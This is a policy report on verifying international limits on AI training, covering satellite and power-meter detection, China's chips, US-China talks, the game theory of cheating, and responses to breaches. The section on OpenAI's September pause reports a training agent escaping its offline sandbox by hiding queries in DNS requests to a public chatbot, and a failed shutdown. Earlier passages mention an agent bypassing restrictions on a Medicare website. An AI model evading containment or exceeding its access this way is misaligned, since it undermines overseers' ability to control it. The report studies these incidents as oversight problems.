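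Inspectors may be able to locate AI chips from electricity records, because a data centre uses almost as much power at night as during the day, unlike most offices and shops. But cryptocurrency mines, smelters and chemical plants also have steady demand, so a steady 10 MW load alone doesn't identify an AI site. Inspectors would also depend on records from local power companies, which a cheating government could falsify.

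A country can use satellites to look for another country's data centres without its permission. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so analysts look for cooling equipment. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW and can fit into a building of 2,000 square metres, but it usually has cooling towers that would look out of place on an ordinary building of that size. A data centre with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a shipping container.

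One image-recognition program that Koopmanschap and Barten cite found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller sites. This is a single study using public images, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the estimates also assume that nobody is hiding the building. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a country making a serious effort might hide between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, a range that includes the 32,000 in the example.

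The treaty proposals being compared would forbid training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The table shows what each limit would mean for a 90-day run at one undeclared site.

| Limit | B300 chips needed | Power | Chance of finding the site from space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 129,000 | 257 MW | Good |
| 10²⁶ | 12,900 | 26 MW | Good unless somebody hides the site |
| 10²⁵ | 1,290 | 2.6 MW | Poor |
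| 10²⁴ | 129 | 0.26 MW | Almost none |

Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and a limit low enough to cover them would apply to sites that satellites probably can't find. Negotiators therefore face a difficult choice, because a limit that satellites can help enforce would allow many of today's frontier models.

The staff of a secret AI project would be harder to hide than a small building. OpenAI's published credits for GPT-4 name 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google named 1,254 for its Gemini models. Those lists probably leave out many who built and maintained the data centres. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees privately read parts of their employer's declaration and meet inspectors regularly in person. An engineer who knew about an undeclared site could then tell the inspectors without arranging a secret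 meeting. Inspectors could also interview other staff and look for inconsistencies, and intelligence agencies could intercept messages or recruit informants. These agencies have often been the first to tell the International Atomic Energy Agency about nuclear violations.

Such methods need no new technology, and they still work when training is spread across many buildings. However, a government can choose a small, loyal team and threaten anyone who talks, and AI is taking over work that once required many engineers. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence as three largely independent layers of protection. If each had a 50% chance of exposing a secret project, and they were fully independent, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 87.5%. The real chance would probably be lower, because strict secrecy would weaken all three at once.

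### What outsiders know about China's chips

Outsiders can estimate a data centre's power capacity from satellite images, without an inspection. Cottier and Bye, writing for Epoch AI, did this for Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. They measured the cooling equipment on its roofs and estimated that four buildings could supply 286 MW to computing equipment. Water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured traces around moving fans suggested that three of the buildings were already operating.

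They combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales and calculated that the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones in operation. Together these equal about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about a fourteenth of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

Horinger could perform 10²⁶ useful operations in about 36 days at the central estimate, with a range of 20 to 80 days. Huawei's less mature software might make it slower. A foreign government can therefore be fairly sure that Horinger could exceed a limit of 10²⁶ operations within three months, but it can't tell from the images whether Horinger has done so. To find out, it would need meters, records or people inside the site.

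China's weaker chips would make a secret site easier to find because they use more power for the same computing performance. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the operating buildings at Horinger supply about 170 MW to computing equipment, or 2.1 kilowatts for each H100's worth of performance. The 90-day run in the example would take about 42,000 Ascend 910Cs and 67 MW, more than twice the power that B300s would need.

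But most of China's chips are elsewhere. Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of March 2026, and Horinger had used only about 11% of them by August. In theory, the rest could perform 19 such runs at once. Huawei has shelved its plans to sell AI chips worldwide because domestic demand exceeds supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*), so these chips would probably stay in China. The Chinese company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. If Chinese developers can train large models on domestic chips, a register of Nvidia's exports would miss a growing part of what they can do.

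Foreign suppliers' records also have gaps. Epoch AI reports that in 2024 and 2025 Huawei stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of processor material and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. Chinese factories are now making more of this memory. An accurate register would therefore need Huawei's own production records and inspectors at Chinese factories.

Chinese companies may also use chips in other countries over the internet. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government can't know how China uses computing power without something like identity checks on customers. A treaty would have to require both a count of the chips in each country and reports from cloud companies on their large customers.

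China would have an even larger job checking the United States. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal to about 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia produces the equivalent of 23 million. If inspectors could account for 99% of Nvidia's output, the other 1% would equal 230,000 H100s. That is about a quarter of Huawei's annual output, and enough for seven simultaneous 90-day runs of 10²⁶ operations each. Nvidia sells chips to many countries, but a large share goes to American companies. Chinese negotiators could therefore reasonably ask for a smaller margin of error in the United States than in China.

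They would also want frequent visits. The computing power of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a year-old declaration could understate the largest site's computing power by a factor of three.

### Which agreements countries could check

Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that countries could already verify a joint AI project, because institutions set up for such projects usually give members enough information to see that nobody is misusing the shared resources. Countries could also verify some agreements to share chips or knowledge, if the provider accepted the risk of misuse. They could not yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but the researchers thought this could be possible after five years of serious work. The table applies these findings and the other evidence to the kinds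 of agreement AI developers have proposed.

| Agreement | When countries could check it | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A joint research project | Now | Whether members also run secret projects |
| A cap on the number of very large data centres | Now, roughly | Hidden or small sites, and what the chips do |
| Exchange of test results and incident reports | Now, for whether reports arrive | Whether the reports are true and complete |
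| A limit on training at declared sites | After several years of engineering | Small unexplained amounts of computing |
| A rule that only tested models may run | After several years of engineering | Models at undeclared sites |
| A waiting period before a model helps with AI research | Probably later | What the staff used the model for |
| A limit on new algorithms or small experiments | Perhaps never | Almost everything |

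Exchanging reports, which is close to what OpenAI asked for at the UN in September, would be useful. But *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a UN brief for policymakers, says that self-reporting doesn't replace external oversight. A shared limit on perplexity, which OpenAI suggested in November, would need much more than reports. Inspectors could measure declared models in the neutral data centre, but not models they didn't know about.

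Amodei has acknowledged that an agreement with authoritarian governments would be difficult to verify, and his proposed waiting period shows why. Evaluators inside an American company can look at access records and ask engineers what they used a model for. A foreign inspector would need similar access to daily work in a rival's most secretive laboratories, or a way to prove from the chips which model did which job.

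Countries could start with the simpler checks while engineers worked on the rest. They could exchange chip registers, invite inspectors to count chips at the largest sites, and compare the results with satellite images. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the US government's AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. The two countries could test power meters on a few ordinary commercial data centres long before either agreed to a limit, so that they would learn of any failures before a treaty depended on the meters.

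Algorithms are harder to monitor because a researcher can write one down in a few pages and carry it anywhere. Testing a new idea may take only a few chips. Sixteen H100s, drawing about 22 kilowatts, can perform 10²² operations in 18 days, and satellites would not detect them. To prevent such work, inspectors would have to monitor individual researchers and ordinary computers, which few governments would allow a rival to do.

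This matters even for a treaty that only limits large training runs. If better algorithms halved every year the computing power needed to train a dangerous model, the 90-day run on B300s would need about 6 MW after two years instead of 26 MW. Satellites can't reliably find facilities that small. Baker and colleagues doubt that a treaty restricting a fixed amount of computing power or a fixed set of abilities could prevent violations indefinitely. They think verification could instead give countries time to understand the newest models and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

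## Getting governments to agree and responding to a breach

Inspectors have nothing to check until governments agree on a limit. By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of accidents, but neither had agreed to let the other inspect its laboratories or data centres. Many other governments want a stronger agreement, though most have no frontier developers.

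### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI around the time of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the same time.

On 25 September the White House announced that the talks would continue and that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes China's State Council confirming both points the next day in nearly identical words. In the quoted passages, neither government defined an incident or set a deadline for reporting one.

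The channel could still be valuable, because accidents already cross borders. In June an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records, but the Australian authorities heard about it only in September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). If an agent did the same to a Chinese ministry, Beijing might take it for an American attack. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need to get used to talking before that happens.

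The Washington summit produced no limit on AI. Xi called for the technology to stay under human control. Trump said he would leave regulation "exactly where it is" and described the Justice Department as the main guardrail, as Mills (2026) reported in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*.

Trump's language had changed by 19 November, when he met Xi in Shenzhen. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the only concrete detail, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

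Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the Chinese account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". That wording covers all AI but is too general to check. Bessent's wording is more specific, but Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how it would work. An officer might approve each strike individually or sign a list of 500 targets every morning, and both governments could call either practice human involvement.

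### What other governments want

China has offered its own plans for an international body. In October 2023 it published a Global AI Governance Initiative, in which it supported UN talks on an institution to govern AI and opposed "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of technology. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed what became the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wants to host in Shanghai. President Xi Jinping promoted it to Asian and Pacific leaders that November. The organisation would help countries share AI and coordinate their rules, and China has also been courting them with free open models. Such offers may appeal to a country like Kenya, which wants to use AI and has no frontier laboratory to inspect, but they would not help Washington find out what Chinese developers are training.

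Kenya's president was also among the leaders who signed the September call for mandatory testing, which the President of the Republic of Finland published. The signatories asked UN members to "explore" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when a model crosses a capability threshold. They also wanted governments to share reports of serious incidents. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

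Those absences leave the signatories with little direct authority over frontier developers, but they have some leverage. The European Commission, whose president signed, can order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market. The Dutch prime minister also signed, and the Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes the machines used to manufacture chips.

Non-American governments also have a selfish reason to want an agreement, because those that depend on American models would like some say in when they lose access. Washington's decision in June to cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 caused "a major panic" among AI thinkers outside the United States, according to Manthorpe in *Andy Burnham's AI Question*.

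Britain hopes to bring the absent powers in through the G20, a group of large economies that it will chair in 2027. All six governments missing from the September call belong to it. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November he proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four aims, set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

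- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The third aim comes closest to inspection. Britain's AI Security Institute will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries. But the G20 works by consensus, so either the United States or China could insist on a weaker compact, and G20 declarations are not binding. Britain also has no law requiring developers to submit models to its own institute, which weakens its case for asking other countries to pass one.

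### Why two rivals may reject a limit they both want

Suppose the United States and China both think a shared limit on training would be safer than a race. Each would still worry that the other would secretly break the limit while it complied. The table shows a score for each outcome, with the American score first. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters for the basic problem.

| | China keeps the limit | China secretly breaks it |
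|---|---|---|
| **The United States keeps the limit** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **The United States secretly breaks it** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China keeps the limit, the United States gets 3 by keeping it and 4 by cheating. If China cheats, the United States gets 0 by keeping the limit and 1 by cheating. Cheating is therefore better for the United States in both cases, and the same is true for China. So both countries cheat and get 1, although both would have preferred 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

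Verification changes the choice by making it likely that a cheat gets caught. Assume that a country that discovers cheating drops the limit before it has lost any ground, so that both countries race and each gets 1. Keeping the limit then pays better than cheating on a rival that keeps it if:

chance of detection > (C − K) ÷ (C − R)

A country scores K when both countries keep the limit, C when it cheats undetected, and R when both race. If detected cheating leads both countries to race, cheating lowers a country's expected score when the chance of detection is above (C − K) ÷ (C − R). With the numbers in the table, this is (4 − 3) ÷ (4 − 1), or one third, so inspectors don't have to catch every violation to make cheating a losing choice.

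Better inspection also reduces how much the countries have to trust each other. With a 50% chance of detecting cheating, a country should stay within the limit only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. With a 90% chance, it can stay within the limit even if it thinks there is only a 6% chance that its rival will, because it would probably discover the cheating in time.

The scores also depend on how dangerous leaders think the technology is. If they think a secret model might escape from its builders, cheating alone might be worth only 2. A country that expected its rival to keep the limit would then have no reason to break it. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. A leader who thinks that way will see less to gain from a limit, however good the inspectors are.

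### How chips change the bargain

The United States has far more computing power than China, partly because it restricts exports of advanced chips. This lead makes being deceived less dangerous. American models were four to seven months ahead in the British hacking tests, so a secret Chinese training run discovered after 90 days might not have caught up, even if American developers had made no progress in that time. But the lead also makes it harder to hold the United States to a limit, because it expects to do well in a race.

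This table applies the formula to several situations, again with invented scores.

| Whose choice | Both keep the limit (K) | Cheating undetected (C) | Both race (R) | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either country, if they are equal | 3 | 4 | 1 | 33% |
| The United States, with a strong lead | 3 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| China, if the limit keeps it behind | 1.5 | 4 | 1 | 83% |
| China, if chip controls also make cheating less useful | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
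| China, if it receives chips for keeping the limit | 3.5 | 4 | 1 | 17% |

Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. His company, Anthropic, has argued for the controls for some time. Chhabra (2025), testifying to a Senate committee for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. In an essay about two possible futures for 2028, Anthropic wrote that the main task for America and its allies was to avoid "squandering our advantage". A written answer to a House committee, published by the U.S. Congress (2025), put stronger export controls first among three ways to advance international norms for AI. It cited an admission by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, that Chinese laboratories need up to four times as much computing power for comparable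 results.

Controls can support an agreement because they reduce what China could gain from cheating and make a secret site harder to equip. They may also convince Beijing that it can't win a race, which would make a limit more attractive.

The objection is that China would have to accept a limit that kept it in second place. In the table, this raises the required chance of detection from 33% to 83%, which inspectors looking for small hidden data centres could not achieve. The controls lower it to 50% if they halve the value of cheating. Which effect is larger depends on how well the controls work, and Huawei's growing output suggests they will become less effective.

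Some Chinese observers already suspect the motives behind a slowdown. In the Beijing News, Luo (2026) wrote in *OpenAI呼吁"踩刹车"背后* that the recent accidents were real and the warnings sincere. But he pointed out that the companies asking everyone to slow down were the leading ones, and argued that rules had to treat all developers alike. According to BigGo Finance, Washington tightened its restrictions on chip sales to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. That must have strengthened the suspicion.

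Export controls give the United States leverage over China's behaviour only if it is willing to lift some of them in exchange for concessions. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in exchange for a quarter of the revenue, so access to chips is already open to negotiation. The United States could instead sell the chips to data centres that China had registered and fitted with power meters, and stop deliveries if inspectors found a violation. China would then have a reason to stay in the agreement, and its rivals would learn where the chips were.

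The chips would stay in China after delivery and could make cheating more valuable. If they raised the value of cheating from 4 to 5, the required chance of detection would rise from 17% to 38%, still below the 50% needed when chip controls stay in place and no chips are on offer. Small shipments would limit this risk. The United States could also keep its controls on chipmaking machines, because the machines would help China for much longer than any batch of chips.

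### Deciding that somebody has cheated

When one superpower accuses another of violating an arms control treaty, the dispute can last for years. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated a treaty limiting missile defences. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and later dismantled the radar. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by a 1987 treaty. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Those five years are long enough for twenty consecutive 90-day AI training runs.

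Part of the delay comes from having no neutral judge. If each country decides for itself whether the other has broken the agreement, it can make a false accusation when it wants to leave. It may also have good evidence from a spy or an intercepted message that it can't show anyone. A joint commission of the two countries can clear up misunderstandings, but each side can block a finding against itself. Independent inspectors would be more credible, though both governments would have to agree in advance to accept their findings.

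If a meter reading suggested forbidden training, an AI agreement could let inspectors quickly order a short halt at that site and ask for the records. Governments would decide later, and more slowly, whether a violation had occurred and what to do about it.

Short halts would be tolerable even with many false alarms. Power meters at 500 sites would be expected to produce roughly 180 false alarms a year. If each one stopped one site for three days, the sites would lose 540 of their combined 182,500 working days, or 0.3%. Owners would object more strongly if a halt interrupted service to customers, so when inspectors can identify the suspicious job, the order should cover only that job.

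The agreement would also have to treat accidents differently from cheating. By mid-September OpenAI had found about 24 cases of agents misbehaving and was still looking for more, according to Luo. If reporting an accident always brought sanctions, companies and governments would have a strong reason not to report it. A country might instead face no penalty for an accident it reported within, say, three days, and a heavy penalty for one it hid.

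### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI had trouble carrying out a halt on its own computers. On 20 September, it was training an agent to work out who had written an article, using blog posts and information about people. The training environment was supposed to have no live internet access. When ordinary searches failed, the agent tried to connect anyway and found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. It hid questions in DNS requests, sent them to a public chatbot and received the answers the same way. Luo reports that it first asked for the capital of France to test the method.

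OpenAI's monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and staff did not manage to end the run manually until two and a half hours later, TechSpot reports. Luo adds that staff were unsure whether to stop it, that the monitors had not correctly flagged earlier attempts, and that a separate system for spotting unusual DNS traffic did not cover that training environment.

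OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. It resumed this work on 1 October, after 11 days. It did not resume training the model that had reached the internet, and planned to start a new run instead. The pause became public only on 26 September. A rival government relying on announcements would not have known about the accident or the pause for most of a week.

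In *Control Room*, OpenAI has since described a central system for stopping its models. The system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and it also stops output if the system itself fails. If it had been working on 20 September and staff had acted as soon as they saw the alert, the run would have ended in under 19 minutes. Nearly all of that time would have been spent noticing the problem, so a faster shutdown system is of little use without good monitors and someone with clear authority to use it.

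EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now also has teams of its models try to break out of its training environments to find weaknesses, and requires a model to pass a safety review before staff can use it outside research. The company does not rule out another escape. It has also held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, that needed more time to meet its standards.

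Larkfield, the hypothetical developer that spends $5 billion a year on AI, would spend about $150 million during an 11-day stop. If it finishes a model every 120 days, the stop would also take up 9% of the time it has for each one. The real loss would be smaller, because chips that aren't training can serve customers. OpenAI had more demand than it could meet that month and had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). The safety measures also keep using computing power, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes. A rival without such monitoring could use that computing power to improve its models.

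Rivals also did not join OpenAI's earlier pause in August, when the company stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic replied that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic may have been right about its own models, and it broke no promise because it had not agreed to pause. But OpenAI was in the same position as a country that keeps a limit while its rival races ahead.

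This helps explain why OpenAI wants rules that bind everyone. In September Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with other laboratories, and Siddiqui reported that agreement might be difficult. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September while its own training was still suspended, argued that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI was already preparing such evidence, so a general requirement would add little to its work and would slow any competitor that had none. The request is self-interested, but the requirement would also put the next company that needs to pause at less of a disadvantage.

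### What other countries could do about a breach

Between countries, the quickest responses depend on the government that is accused of cheating, and the ones that don't are slow.

| Response | Who could order it | How soon it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt a training run | The government where the chips are | Minutes, with a system like OpenAI's | That government may refuse or deny that the run exists |
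| Withdraw a model | The developer's government, or any country within its own market | Hours | People can keep using copies of the weights |
| Stop chip exports | Countries that make chips or chipmaking machines | Months | Delivered chips keep working |
| Trade or financial sanctions | Any country or group of countries | Months or years | The target can retaliate |
| Drop the limit | Any party to the agreement | Weeks | The race starts again |

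Outsiders can check a halt, because a site's power use changes when its chips stop training. But no outside body could force a halt if the government refused, unless the chips needed a licence to keep running. Neither country is likely to let its rival control that licence.

The strongest threat against a country that imports chips is to cut off its supply, but this would not stop a training run already under way. If the largest data centres keep doubling their computing power every seven months, a country that matched its rival and then received no new chips would have half its rival's computing power after seven months and a quarter after 14. A secret 90-day training run would finish well before the seven-month mark. A cutoff is therefore more useful as a threat than as a response to a breach, and the threat weakens as China makes more of its own chips.

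China would need some way to punish an American violation. It can't cut off American developers' chips, but it refines most of the world's rare earths, which many manufacturers depend on. In October 2025 it announced sweeping export controls on them, then suspended the controls within weeks as part of a trade truce. At Shenzhen the two leaders agreed to maintain the truce, according to BigGo Finance. Punishing an AI violation through trade could put the truce at risk, so either government might overlook a small breach to protect a much larger economic relationship.

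Dropping the limit is the only response either country could make without anyone's permission, and the payoff table is based on the assumption that they would do it. The threat to do so is believable only if a country can restart quickly, so it would want to keep its chips, staff and saved weights ready during any pause, as OpenAI did for 11 days. Its rival would have to tolerate those preparations, and would want inspectors on site to confirm that the work had not already restarted.
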